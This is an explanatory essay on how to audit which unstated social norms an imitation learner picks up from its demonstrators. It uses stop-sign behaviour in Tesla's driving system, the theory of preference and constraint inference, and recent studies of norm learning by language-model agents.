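# Auditing which unstated norms an imitation learner has absorbed from its demonstrators

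## What demonstrators leave unsaid and how a learner picks it up

An imitation learner is a machine learning system that engineers train to reproduce recorded behaviour. It may be a robot arm, a driving system or a language model. The people (sometimes other models) whose behaviour it copies are its demonstrators. A driver recorded crossing a junction also shows how much room to leave a cyclist, and someone who writes model answers for a chatbot also shows how often to apologise. Hardly anyone writes such conventions down, but the learner can pick them up along with the skill. Auditing a learner for unstated norms means finding out which ones it has picked up.

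In August 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a drive through Palo Alto in a car running version 12 of the company's Full Self-Driving system (FSD), which had learned from video of people driving Teslas. Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, reports Musk saying that the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs. At one intersection the car slowed for the sign, rolled over the painted line and kept going. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that by Tesla's data only 0.5 percent of humans actually stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had trained the system specially to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

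In Notebookcheck's account of the same drive, *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first said about 5 percent, and Elluswamy corrected him, saying that 0.5 percent of drivers come to a complete stop at all stop signs. On that reading, a driver who stops fully at nine signs out of ten counts as someone who does not stop. *Glucose Control, Sleep, Obesity, and Real-World Driver Safety at Stop Intersections* (2022), a study of drivers with type 1 diabetes, counted by approach and found 1,140 full stops in 3,004 recorded approaches, or 38 percent. A learner trains on approaches, so Tesla's figure may be a poor guide to how often its training videos showed a full stop.

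Tesla had an earlier recall over stop signs, for a function it had designed itself. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers 53,822 vehicles with a "rolling stop" function released in October 2020. The function let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had enabled it, no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists were near, visibility was sufficient and every road into the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car stopped fully. Tesla switched the function off with a software update. Anyone with access to the design could read these conditions. Version 12 could produce much the same behaviour without containing such a list, so an auditor would have to infer the conditions from the car's behaviour.

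### The imitation objective

Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats copying as prediction. Each demonstration supplies pairs of a situation s and the action a that the demonstrator took in it. The learner's policy gives every possible action in a situation a probability, p(a | s), and training adjusts the policy to maximise

Σᵢ log p(aᵢ | sᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. Supervised fine-tuning applies the same formula to a language model. The situation is the prompt plus whatever part of the example response has already appeared, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

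Suppose one kind of situation occurs N times in the recordings, and the demonstrators take action a in n(a) of them. If the policy gives action a probability p(a), that situation contributes Σ n(a) log p(a) to the total log-likelihood. Maximising this while keeping the probabilities summed to 1 makes n(a)/p(a) equal for every action, so p(a) = n(a)/N. The best-scoring policy therefore takes each action as often as the demonstrators did, regardless of why they took it.

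Skill and convention can also sit inside a single action. A rolling stop consists of braking for the junction and then creeping across the line without halting. By the rules of probability,

log p(brake, creep | s) = log p(brake | s) + log p(creep | brake, s)

The imitation loss gives equal weight to braking, which keeps the car from hitting someone, and creeping, which is a local custom. Similarly, when a chatbot learns from example answers, the loss gives the tokens that state a correct fact the same weight as those that add a polite disclaimer.

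With this objective alone, engineers steer the result mainly by choosing the demonstrations. *Cars that learn from humans*, a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, describes how Tesla had human labellers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, grade clips of customers' driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and only clips that met this standard went into training. This removes some bad driving, but it also brings in a second group of people with unstated standards, since the labellers had to judge for themselves what counted as five-star driving, such as whether it includes stopping at an empty junction at midnight.

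*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) makes a more targeted choice of examples to teach a driving model how to behave at stop signs. Where the recorded driver came to a complete stop for a real sign, the recorded path is the expert example. In scenes where the sign is on the cross street, the expert example shows the car driving through without braking for it, so that the model does not learn to brake at every stop sign in view.

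### Norms, regularities, preferences and constraints

A regularity is any consistent pattern in behaviour, whether or not anyone regards it as a rule. Norms are a narrower class. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026), a test of how well AI agents pick up the customs of a simulated community, defines a norm as a public classification of behaviour into permissible and impermissible that is backed by observable sanctions and not dictated by physical limits or the agent's own task. In the simulation, an agent cannot pass through a wall, but it can enter a forbidden zone, and a red X then marks it for everyone to see.

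*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* defines a norm as an instruction that enough people in a community follow and also demand that each other follow. Lining up to order coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because nobody demands it of anyone. Sanctions often follow a breach, but a norm can exist without ever having needed enforcement. This definition is the more practical one for an auditor because a set of recordings may contain no breach and so no sanction, though sanctions are very good evidence where they do occur. An unstated norm is therefore a rule that a group follows and expects others to follow, but that is not put into words in the instructions or the data.

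Drivers' behaviour at real stop signs is hard to sort into these classes. Johannes Feest, in *Compliance with Legal Regulations* (1968), watched drivers at three intersections in Berkeley, California. When there was cross traffic, 78 percent made a full stop, compared with 15 percent when there was none. Feest then set the cross-traffic cases aside because nobody could tell whether those drivers had stopped for the sign or because it seemed impossible to proceed. Of the 391 drivers remaining in the full sample, 62 percent made a rolling stop, which Feest remarked is arguably permitted by the "living law".

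That would make the rolling stop a permission, which is weaker than a requirement. Feest's figures fit this reading fairly well. Of drivers with passengers, 21 percent stopped fully, compared with 10 percent of those alone, so company seems to have pushed people towards the official rule. There is also a hint of the opposite pressure, as one Tesla owner in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) admitted to getting frustrated with drivers who sit at stop signs too long. If enough drivers feel that way and show it, moving off promptly starts to look like a requirement. Observations from three intersections and one owner's comment are too little evidence to settle the question.

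Recorded behaviour is weak evidence of unstated norms. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that people who comply with a prohibition usually leave nothing to observe. When many people do the same thing, they may do it because they like it rather than because it is a norm. On a hot beach, many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only standing in line is a norm. A behaviour-cloning dataset can contain even less evidence, because it includes signs of disapproval, such as a glare or a muttered complaint, only if the sensors recorded them.

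A learner that can see sanctions may still fail to pick up the norms behind them. In the simulation that Li and colleagues built, every sanction is public, yet the strongest language model they tested finished its task without a violation in only 55.3 percent of episodes. The models made some use of sanctions against themselves but very little use of sanctions against others. Feest distinguishes compliance, which requires awareness of a norm and an intention to follow it, from conformity, which requires only behaviour that matches the norm. A cloned policy can conform to a norm in great detail without representing it as a norm.

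### Silly rules

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a good reason to doubt that an auditor could work out which behaviour a task's purpose requires and treat the rest as suspect convention. The paper divides rules into important ones, where one person's compliance directly benefits somebody else, and "silly rules", such as dress codes, where compliance brings nobody a direct material benefit. Groups still enforce silly rules, and may care about them a great deal.

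The main illustration is arrow-making among the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day on their arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. In one season, ethnographers counted 402 arrows carried on nine foraging trips. The men used nine of those arrows and shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes longer arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him for it, which shows that using dark feathers is a rule rather than a taste.

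Suppose a machine learns arrow-making by watching. If it infers the goal and keeps only the steps that serve it, it will probably skip smoking the feathers and so break the Awá's rules. A behaviour cloner would smoke the feathers as well as straighten the shaft. An auditor who knows only that arrows are for hunting can predict the straight shaft but not the dark feathers, because bright ones would presumably fly just as well. The auditor can learn arbitrary norms only by watching the group or asking its members.

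Such rules are probably common. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, some groups had many silly rules that demanded little of their members. These groups held together better after members wrongly came to doubt that enough others would punish violations, because each extra rule gave them more chances to see violations punished.

Watching also has limits. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained simulated agents to forage for berries, one type of which was poisonous. The poison took effect 100 steps after eating and cut the value of each later berry from 4 points to 1. In one version of the game, the group had a taboo on the poisonous berry. Another version added a taboo on a harmless berry. An agent that broke either taboo was marked, and another agent could then punish it. The punished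 agent lost 35 points and the punisher gained a net 15. An agent could not tell the two taboos apart until it had connected the poison with its delayed effect.

An auditor can also mistake a useful norm for mere ritual. Köster and colleagues mention Latin American groups who add a handful of ash when they cook maize. Those who do it generally cannot explain it except as tradition, but the ash helps the body absorb niacin, which prevents pellagra, a potentially fatal disease. An auditor who dismissed the ash as ritual would be removing a safeguard. It is similarly hard to tell whether a full stop at an empty junction is ritual or safeguard. In its recall report, Tesla accepted that rolling through may raise the risk of collision, but also stated that it knew of no collision the rolling-stop function had caused.

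### A policy for stop signs

Consider an example with invented figures. Engineers record 1,000 approaches to stop signs by ordinary drivers and clone a driving policy from them. *Strategy and safety at stop intersections in older adults* defines a full stop as one where the speed near the stop line falls to about zero, and a rolling stop as one where the driver clearly brakes but passes the line at less than 5 mph. The engineers sort the approaches by these definitions, and every driver in the example does one or the other.

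| Situation | Approaches | Full stops | Rolling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user near the junction | 400 | 360 | 40 |
| Nobody near | 600 | 60 | 540 |

The drivers stop fully on 42 percent of all approaches, which is far from the rate in either row. The best-scoring policy that can tell the two situations apart gives a full stop a probability of 0.90 when somebody is near and 0.10 when nobody is. On the 600 empty approaches, it scores 60 × log 0.10 + 540 × log 0.90, or about −195 using natural logarithms. A policy that followed the traffic code and gave a full stop a probability of 0.99 would score about −2,487 on the same approaches. Training therefore moves the policy far from the written law, though nobody asked for that and no instruction mentions other road users.

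An auditor of this policy has to determine separately what pattern the data contain, what the learner acquired, and whether the demonstrators would endorse it. The table shows only the pattern in the data, which might come from the demonstrators' courtesy, caution or habit.

What the learner acquired can differ from the table. The drivers came to a full stop at empty junctions 10 percent of the time, but a car that always takes the most probable action will never do so, which turns a strong tendency into a fixed rule. The policy may also have learned to respond to something that merely accompanies other road users in the recordings, such as daylight. A language model may have picked up a convention before it saw the demonstrations. *Reading the Room* (2026), a study of whether language models can learn a community's norms, addresses this with 48 norms selected or constructed to be unlikely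 to appear in pretraining data, so a model that follows one must have learned it during the experiment. An auditor of a real chatbot can't assume this, because most of the chatbot's conventions are familiar ones.

Testing the policy cannot show whether people endorse the norms it has learned. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* draws on a large literature showing that people often observe norms they do not endorse. For example, a driver who rolls through an empty junction every morning may still want everyone else's car, and perhaps their own, to stop. Some Tesla owners clearly do endorse the rolling stop, though the regulator opposed it. One owner quoted in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* called it "a natural normal thing to do" in some places, and another was using the system less since it had begun to stop fully.

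## Stating a suspected norm so that evidence can decide it

An auditor needs a candidate rule, which is a precise wording of the norm the learner may have acquired, and a list of rival explanations that would produce the same behaviour. "The car is polite" is too vague to be a candidate rule for the cloned stop-sign policy. It does not specify an action at any junction, so no recording could count against it.

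### The parts of a candidate rule

A candidate rule has a trigger, an action that the trigger requires or forbids, a scope and any exceptions. With invented figures, the suspicion about politeness might become this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Another road user is within 20 metres of the junction |
| Action | Slow to about zero before the line; otherwise roll through at under 5 mph |
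| Scope | All-way stop signs, dry weather, speed limit of 30 mph or less |
| Exceptions | A police officer waves the car on |

This is rule A, or "stop fully only when another road user is present" for short. The trigger includes a distance because an auditor who wrote "near" could move the boundary after seeing the results. The word "only" is ambiguous, so the auditor also has to say whether drivers require each other to roll through an empty junction or merely permit it.

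Li and colleagues wrote each of the 50 norms in NormGym, their simulated community, as a plain sentence plus a condition that a program can check at every move. For example, "Every agent must leave through the bottom door" becomes "if the cell entered is a door, it is the bottom door." A norm's trigger can depend on many things. Twelve of the norms depend only on where an agent steps, and eleven on the direction of its move, the clock or its own past moves. Sixteen concern places in a queue, and eleven concern shared seats, zones and doors, sometimes with different rules for different social groups. An auditor can test a rule only if the recordings contain whatever its trigger depends on. A log of one car's speed and position can't be used to test rule A because it leaves out everybody else.

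It is easy to find different norms in the same collection that fit the same behavior. An agent that leaves through the bottom door complies with both "everyone must use the bottom door" and "nobody may use the left door". One that moves on turns 2, 4 and 6 may be following "move only on even turns" or "never move on two turns in a row". If it then waits for two turns and moves on turn 9, it has broken the first of these rules but not the second.

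A rival explanation can be something other than a norm. Drivers may stop at a stop sign out of habit or because a car is in the way, and Feest set aside cases with cross traffic in his Berkeley study to rule out the second explanation. The example also needs a rival norm, rule B: "stop fully only where the view is blocked". Busy junctions often have buildings or parked vans on the corner, so the two rules could lead to the same behavior nearly all the time.

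### Deciding cases and the odds

A deciding case is a situation where the candidate rule and a rival predict different actions. The table compares rules A and B with the explanation that drivers stop only when something is physically in their way.

| Situation | Rule A | Rule B | Something in the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waiting on the pavement, clear view | Full stop | Roll | Roll |
| Nobody near, view blocked | Roll | Full stop | Roll |
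| Pedestrian waiting on the pavement, view blocked | Full stop | Full stop | Roll |
| Nobody near, clear view | Roll | Roll | Roll |
| Car crossing directly ahead | Full stop | Full stop | Full stop |

A junction with a waiting pedestrian and a clear view is the most useful case for testing rule A, because neither rival explanation predicts a full stop there. An empty junction with a blocked view can distinguish A from B, but not from physical necessity.

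Suppose that drivers do what the right rule predicts 90 percent of the time. If a driver stops fully for the waiting pedestrian with a clear view, that action had a probability of 0.9 under rule A and 0.1 under rule B. By Bayes' rule,

odds of A over B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(action | A) / P(action | B)

so this one stop multiplies the odds by 9. Three such results multiply them by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A result that goes the other way divides them by 9, so three for and one against leave a factor of 81. Where both rules predict a full stop, the ratio is 0.9/0.9 = 1 and the odds stay where they were.

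Most of a large dataset may therefore not help decide between the two rules. In the invented recordings, suppose the view was blocked at 398 of the 400 approaches with somebody near, and clear at 599 of the 600 others. Then 997 approaches fit both rules equally well, and only the remaining three can distinguish them. A suspected norm in a chatbot can be stated in the same form. "It apologises too much" might become "it apologises whenever it declines a request", with "it apologises whenever the user sounds annoyed" as the rival. Thousands of refusals to annoyed users would not distinguish these rules, but a few refusals to cheerful users would.

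The figure of 729 assumes that the cases are independent, which they are not if one unusually careful driver made all three approaches. A policy that always takes its most probable action will repeat that action in an identical scene, so running the scene three times yields one case. The figure also assumes that the two rules' predictions differ strongly. If the right rule predicted the action 60 percent of the time and the wrong one 40 percent, each case would multiply the odds by only 1.5, and the auditor would need 17 cases to reach 729. The odds compare only A and B. If both stops happened in daylight and the rolling stop at night, the rule "stop fully in daylight" would fit all three cases just as well as rule A.

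### What people value and how they err

Deciding cases can show that drivers roll through empty junctions, but not whether the drivers want to do this or keep failing to do something else. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this limit is general. They describe a person by a reward function R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

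Many pairs of p and R produce the same π. Take a driver who always rolls through empty junctions. She may value whatever she does and choose competently, hate everything she does and always choose the worst option, or value nothing and have a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. These accounts make identical predictions at every junction, so no case can decide between them. More recordings would not help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows exactly what the person does in every situation.

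*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes a more familiar ambiguity, that many rewards can explain the same behaviour, and lists extra environments among the ways to narrow them down. That can work when the observer knows that the person acts optimally, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it need not work when the person's rationality is also unknown.

Preferring the simplest account probably won't pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair. A program that computes the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the odd accounts above, so they are all about as short as an account can be. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a twin, (−p, −R), in which the person wants the exact opposite and plans exactly backwards. In any reasonable programming language, describing the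 twin takes little more than two extra minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible accounts are long, because they have to describe people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

In their poker example, Alice holds a very strong hand that loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his manner that he does hold them. These aims are opposites, but both lead her to call. Seeing how she reached her decision might show which aim she had, as long as the observer correctly understood what each step of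 her reasoning referred to.

An auditor can still test what a policy does. To show that the demonstrators hold the rule as a norm, the auditor also needs evidence of what they want and demand of each other, such as sanctions or interviews, and some assumptions about how to interpret it.

Even predicting what a policy will do gets harder outside the recorded conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. Two different internal models of the world fit every observation equally well, but they disagree once patients start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Under one model, treatment 1 then succeeds for 80 percent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 percent. Under the other, treatment 0 succeeds for 80 percent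 and treatment 1 for 40 percent. An AI that picks the better treatment could therefore choose either one, depending on its internal model, and the observations are not enough to identify that model.

Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can sometimes rule out an action in the new setting, and that this is easier if the new condition was already common in the data. Their results concern agents that choose the best action according to an internal model, which a cloned policy may not do. The results are still a good reason to write the scope of a candidate rule narrowly. For example, evidence gathered on dry roads supports rule A only for dry roads.

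### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing premises normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about what people probably want, or what counts as roughly rational, that cannot be learned from observation alone. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share many of these assumptions. An auditor will rely on some too and should write them down beside the candidate rule.

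The most common assumption is noisy rationality, that people choose better actions more often. The probability of action a in situation s is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), where Q is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At the empty junctions in the example, drivers rolled nine times as often as they stopped, so β(Q_roll − Q_stop) = log 9, or about 2.2. Under this assumption, the drivers value rolling more than stopping.

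Noisy rationality gives that answer because it treats whatever people usually do as what they want. If most drivers misjudged their speed and thought they had stopped, it would imply that they like rolling. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. Noisy rationality gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work or wanted to finish even later.

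Small mistakes in the assumed model can also make the inferred reward badly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between the inferred and the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. If the analyst is even slightly wrong about how steeply people discount the future, the analyst cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, and at 0.5 the two rewards are almost unrelated. A wrong value of β does not have this effect. These are worst cases over every possible reward, and Skalse and Abate accept that a narrower set might avoid some of them. An auditor who compares only a few candidate motives may therefore avoid some of these errors, provided the true motive is among them.

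Shah and colleagues tried to learn the demonstrators' biases instead of assuming them. They had to assume that a demonstrator plans in the same way across similar tasks. This assumption alone can't rule out a demonstrator who has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them, so they also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the observer already knows the rewards in some tasks. In tests on simulated demonstrators, learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network used to model the planner introduced inaccuracies that outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

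The most usable of these assumptions in an audit is probably that the rewards in some tasks are known. During a driving test, nearly everyone wants to stop fully. If drivers fail to stop fully at only 2 percent of signs during their tests, error is a poor explanation for the same drivers rolling through 90 percent of empty junctions on an ordinary day. This argument assumes that people are about as careless in a test as on the way to work, but they are surely more careful in a test.

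The auditor can also collect new demonstrations. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a method in which people first demonstrate a task to a robot without guidance, then repeat it after someone directs their attention to features they may have neglected. The method assumes that only their attention changes, not their values. For the stop sign, the auditor could ask drivers to watch their speed at the line. If they then stopped fully, inattention would be a plausible explanation. But the request might also pressure them to stop, as passengers may have done in Berkeley.

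Demonstrators may also still be learning, like annotators in their first week of writing model answers for a chatbot. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that if an observer assumes only that the demonstrators' average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which action is best, but no method can guarantee to recover how much better it is. Under the stronger assumption that the demonstrators settle into noisy rationality, the observer can also use how often they choose each action to estimate how much better some actions are than others.

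### Norms and the habits that come with them

Demonstrators do many things that nobody requires, and a learner may copy those too. Two studies from late 2026 tested this with language model agents that had to pick up arbitrary norms by watching a group.

In NormGym, a newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café where the other agents follow a hidden norm, except for at least one that breaks it. The newcomer writes down its best guess at the norm as it goes. For each of the 50 norms, it then uses its last guess in three tests in the café and three in another building. Li and colleagues designed the tests to show whether the newcomer follows the norm by making the shortest route to the goal always break it. When the bottom door is forbidden, for example, they send the newcomer to a seat close to that door. A planning program that ignored norms finished every task and broke the norm every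 time.

The 55.3 percent was Claude Opus 5's score in the café tests, and it scored 51.3 percent in the other buildings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 44.0 percent in the café but 90.7 percent when given the norm, so most of its difficulty was in inferring the norm. In one run, it hypothesized that nobody may move within a distance of 6 from an agent of another social group. It observed 173 such moves go unpunished, each of them evidence against the hypothesis, but dropped it only when its own move was penalized.

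Li and colleagues then took eight norms on which GPT-5.6 Sol had scored perfectly and gave all the other agents an irrelevant habit. In some runs they all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every step. Nobody punished an agent for not following the habit. The model still scored 100 percent on six norms and never identified the habit as the norm. It did worse on the other two, which forbid a door. When the bottom door was forbidden, it inferred rules about queueing and right of way from the pauses.

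The sample of eight norms is small and favourable, since one model had already mastered them all. The agents' written guesses from the main experiment look worse. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final guesses, 43 percent were spurious, meaning that the true norm neither included nor implied them. This percentage is only approximate because GPT-5.6 Sol classified the rules. In one case, Claude Opus 5 correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and no-go areas that did not exist.

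*Reading the Room* found much more copying. A newcomer, played by a small language model, discusses exam questions with two other agents, who share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as including a lightning emoji or writing "prablix" instead of "answer". Otherwise they reply "No response." The newcomer mostly failed to follow the norm when it had only a memory of past discussions, so the researchers added a helper model that studies the transcripts and edits the newcomer's drafts. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, the newcomer followed the norm 68.5 percent of the time on average, compared with 34.5 percent when the helper was GPT-5 Nano.

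Some of these failures may reflect trouble counting more than trouble spotting the norm. Newcomers followed norms that set a minimum count, such as using "correct" at least twice, 41.8 percent of the time, but followed norms that set an exact count only 17.2 percent of the time. An agent that uses "true" three times instead of twice may have missed the norm or miscounted. An auditor therefore has to distinguish rules from errors in the learner's behavior as well as in the demonstrators'.

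The researchers next gave individual members of the group habits that nobody enforced. Helpers that followed the norm better also copied more of the habits, and many copied the habits more often than they followed the norm. Copying actions that neither the task nor a norm requires is called over-imitation. When the norm was the lightning emoji, one helper inferred a rule that also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". When the norm was a star, another helper inferred a rule that left out the star and required only "velmish". Helpers designed to attend to sanctions copied the habits somewhat less.

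Children over-imitate too, but *Reading the Room* cites experiments in which preschoolers dropped useless actions once copying them had a downside. To see whether the agents would do the same, the researchers capped answers at 200 words, told the newcomer and its helper about the cap, and gave the group long-winded habits such as opening with a sonnet. With Gemma 4 31B as the helper, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. The researchers infer that the agents kept copying until they had no room left for the answer or the norm. The evidence for this is indirect, but the fall was especially steep for the helpers that had copied most before.

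The two studies used different models and differed in whether the whole group shared a habit or only one member had it, so neither gives a general rate of over-imitation. Both also test learning from context, where a language model reads about the group's behaviour in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. Li and colleagues did fine-tune a small model on 33 of their norms, but they tested it on the other 17, where it reached 13.7 percent at best. An imitation learner learns its demonstrators' behaviour through training, so these percentages do not carry over to it. Over-imitation could well be worse there, because the agents in both studies could learn from sanctions what mattered, while behaviour cloning rewards matching every habit in the recordings.

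An auditor therefore has to test for irrelevant habits as well as the norm. Suppose the recorded drivers who stop for a pedestrian also tend to pull towards the kerb. The cloned policy may pass every test of rule A and still pull towards the kerb when a cyclist is there. The habit needs its own candidate rule, with its own trigger and deciding cases. A habit or circumstance that accompanies the norm can also become a false trigger for it. This mistake is called causal confusion. For each test, the auditor should record separately whether the policy stopped and whether it pulled towards the kerb, because a policy that copies both behaviours will pass a test that only checks for stopping.

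## Inferring unstated rules from recorded behaviour

An auditor may want to search the recordings for rules that nobody has suspected. Some methods look for behaviour shared by people with different desires, others for actions that would benefit people but that nobody takes, and others for short statements in a formal language that fit the record. All of them work on trajectories, which record the situations a demonstrator passed through and the actions they took. They return candidate rules, which the auditor still has to test against rival explanations in cases where the predictions differ.

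### Behaviour that different people share

A visitor to an unfamiliar cafeteria sees someone carry their tray to a return point. That person may like tidying up, or they may be following a norm. *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior* (Tan and Ong, 2019) proposes that people distinguish these explanations by treating desires as particular to each person and norms as constraints on everyone.

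Stops by several drivers are stronger evidence of a norm than repeated stops by one driver, who may just like stopping. As an invented example, suppose that without a norm, half of all drivers like to stop fully for a waiting pedestrian and do so 90 percent of the time, while the rest do so 10 percent of the time. With a norm, everyone stops 90 percent of the time. If ten different drivers each stop once, each stop has a probability of 0.9 with the norm and 0.5 without it, so the ten stops multiply the odds of a norm by (0.9/0.5)¹⁰, or about 357. If one driver makes all ten stops, the odds only double, because there was already an even chance that this driver likes stopping. An auditor therefore needs to know who made each recording. This calculation can't distinguish a norm from other shared influences, so ten drivers who picked up the same habit at the same driving school would also produce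 a factor of 357.

Tan and Ong's model includes sanctions too. Whether an actor complies depends on the norm and the actor's own desire. If the actor breaks the norm, whether an onlooker objects depends on the norm and the onlooker's desire. They tested the model on 200 people in the United States with two stories, one about leaving a tray in a restaurant and one about dropping paper in the street. Some participants estimated the model's inputs, such as how likely someone is to return a tray if there is a norm and they don't want to. Others judged how likely it was that the norm existed after seeing what the characters did. Tan and Ong combined the input estimates using Bayes' rule and compared the results with these judgements.

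The version of the model in which norms affect both desires and actions correlated with people's judgements at 0.944 for the tray story and 0.934 for the litter story. A version with desires but no norm also reached 0.944 for the tray but only 0.772 for the litter, so the litter story is better evidence that people reason about norms separately from desires. Participants thought a norm less likely after someone broke it and more likely again after someone objected. The experiment tested how people infer norms but could not test whether their inferences are correct.

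Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, could check this because they chose the norms themselves. In their simulated community, agents gather apples beside a river, and the apples grow back more slowly as the river gets dirtier. A newcomer watches three experienced agents for 300 steps and considers 68 possible norms. Some are prohibitions, such as not entering someone else's territory where there are apples. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline, such as requiring a cleaner to clean the river within 20 steps once it is more than 30 percent polluted. For each norm, the newcomer works out how agents who wanted apples would act if that were the only norm, and uses Bayes' rule to compare this with how the experienced agents act.

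When the experienced agents followed five norms, the newcomer learned 83 percent of them on average. But only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, or roughly four true rules and nine false ones. One false rule banned moving while the river was more than 55 percent polluted. No agent had broken this rule, because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty. Oldenburg and Tan call such rules "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions". Similarly, recordings from a town without trams would fit a ban on overtaking trams. Other false rules overlapped with true ones, for example by imposing the same duty at a different pollution threshold. The newcomer assessed each norm separately, so strong evidence for one did not count against its near-duplicates.

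The newcomer also had trouble learning a real obligation, which was that farmers must pay their cleaner in apples. Farmers had to run after the cleaner to pay and often failed. The newcomer took these failures as evidence against the norm and gave it an average probability of only 0.4. An auditor who uses this method has to supply a list of possible norms and a model of what the demonstrators want. If the true norm is not on the list, the method can only return the listed norms most similar to it.

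### Profitable actions that nobody takes

Inverse constraint learning infers what demonstrators treat as forbidden from the advantageous actions they never take. Suppose there is a petrol station on the corner of a junction with a stop sign. Cutting across its forecourt would save time, but none of the recorded drivers does it. To judge whether this is evidence of an unstated rule, the auditor has to work out how often the drivers would have cut across without one.

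Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of an unconstrained agent, which includes a reward such as a short journey time. The probability of a route ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

where Z is the sum of exp(R) over all possible routes. Adding a constraint removes the forbidden routes from Z, which makes every remaining route more probable. If unconstrained agents would break the rule on a share p of their routes, each permitted route becomes 1/(1 − p) times as likely. For N independent demonstrations that all comply, the constraint multiplies the likelihood of the whole record by 1/(1 − p)ᴺ. The best single constraint is therefore the one that an unconstrained agent would break most often, out of those that no demonstrator breaks.

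If 30 percent of unconstrained routes would cross the forecourt, the probability that 50 demonstrations would all avoid it by chance is 0.7⁵⁰, or about 2 in 100 million, so the absence of crossings is strong evidence of a constraint. If only 1 percent would cross it, perhaps because crossing it rarely saves time, the probability is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 percent, and the absence of crossings is almost no evidence of a constraint.

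More recordings help, but only if the model is accurate. Suppose demonstrators with no rule against a route would take it 1 percent of the time. The probability that it never appears in 1,000 demonstrations is then 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4 in 100,000, so its absence looks like convincing evidence of a rule. If the true share were 0.1 percent, the probability would be about 37 percent. An auditor is unlikely to know the share of such rare routes to within a factor of ten.

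After adding the best constraint, Scobee and Sastry recalculate the predicted routes and look for the next constraint. They stop when another constraint hardly improves the match between predicted and recorded routes. With a lower stopping threshold, the method finds more of the real constraints, but also more false ones. In a test on a 9-by-9 grid, it missed a real ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was to the right, so hardly any agent would have made that move anyway.

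They also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The method placed constraints in the middle of the obstacle, which made all of it unlikely to be visited. It also placed three constraints where there was nothing to avoid. To find out what the volunteers wanted, Scobee and Sastry had first fitted a reward to walks across the same space without the obstacle. An auditor could similarly use the drivers' behaviour at empty junctions in the invented stop-sign recordings as a baseline for what they do when little constrains them.

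Most methods of this kind need a known goal. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually avoid the ambiguity about what people want by taking the reward as given and inferring only the constraints. If the petrol station has speed bumps that the auditor's model leaves out, drivers may avoid it because it is slow, and the method would then wrongly report a prohibition with high confidence.

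The auditor also has to limit the possible constraints. If any set of actions can be a constraint, the best-fitting constraint forbids everything the demonstrators did not happen to do. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering one state, action or feature at a time.

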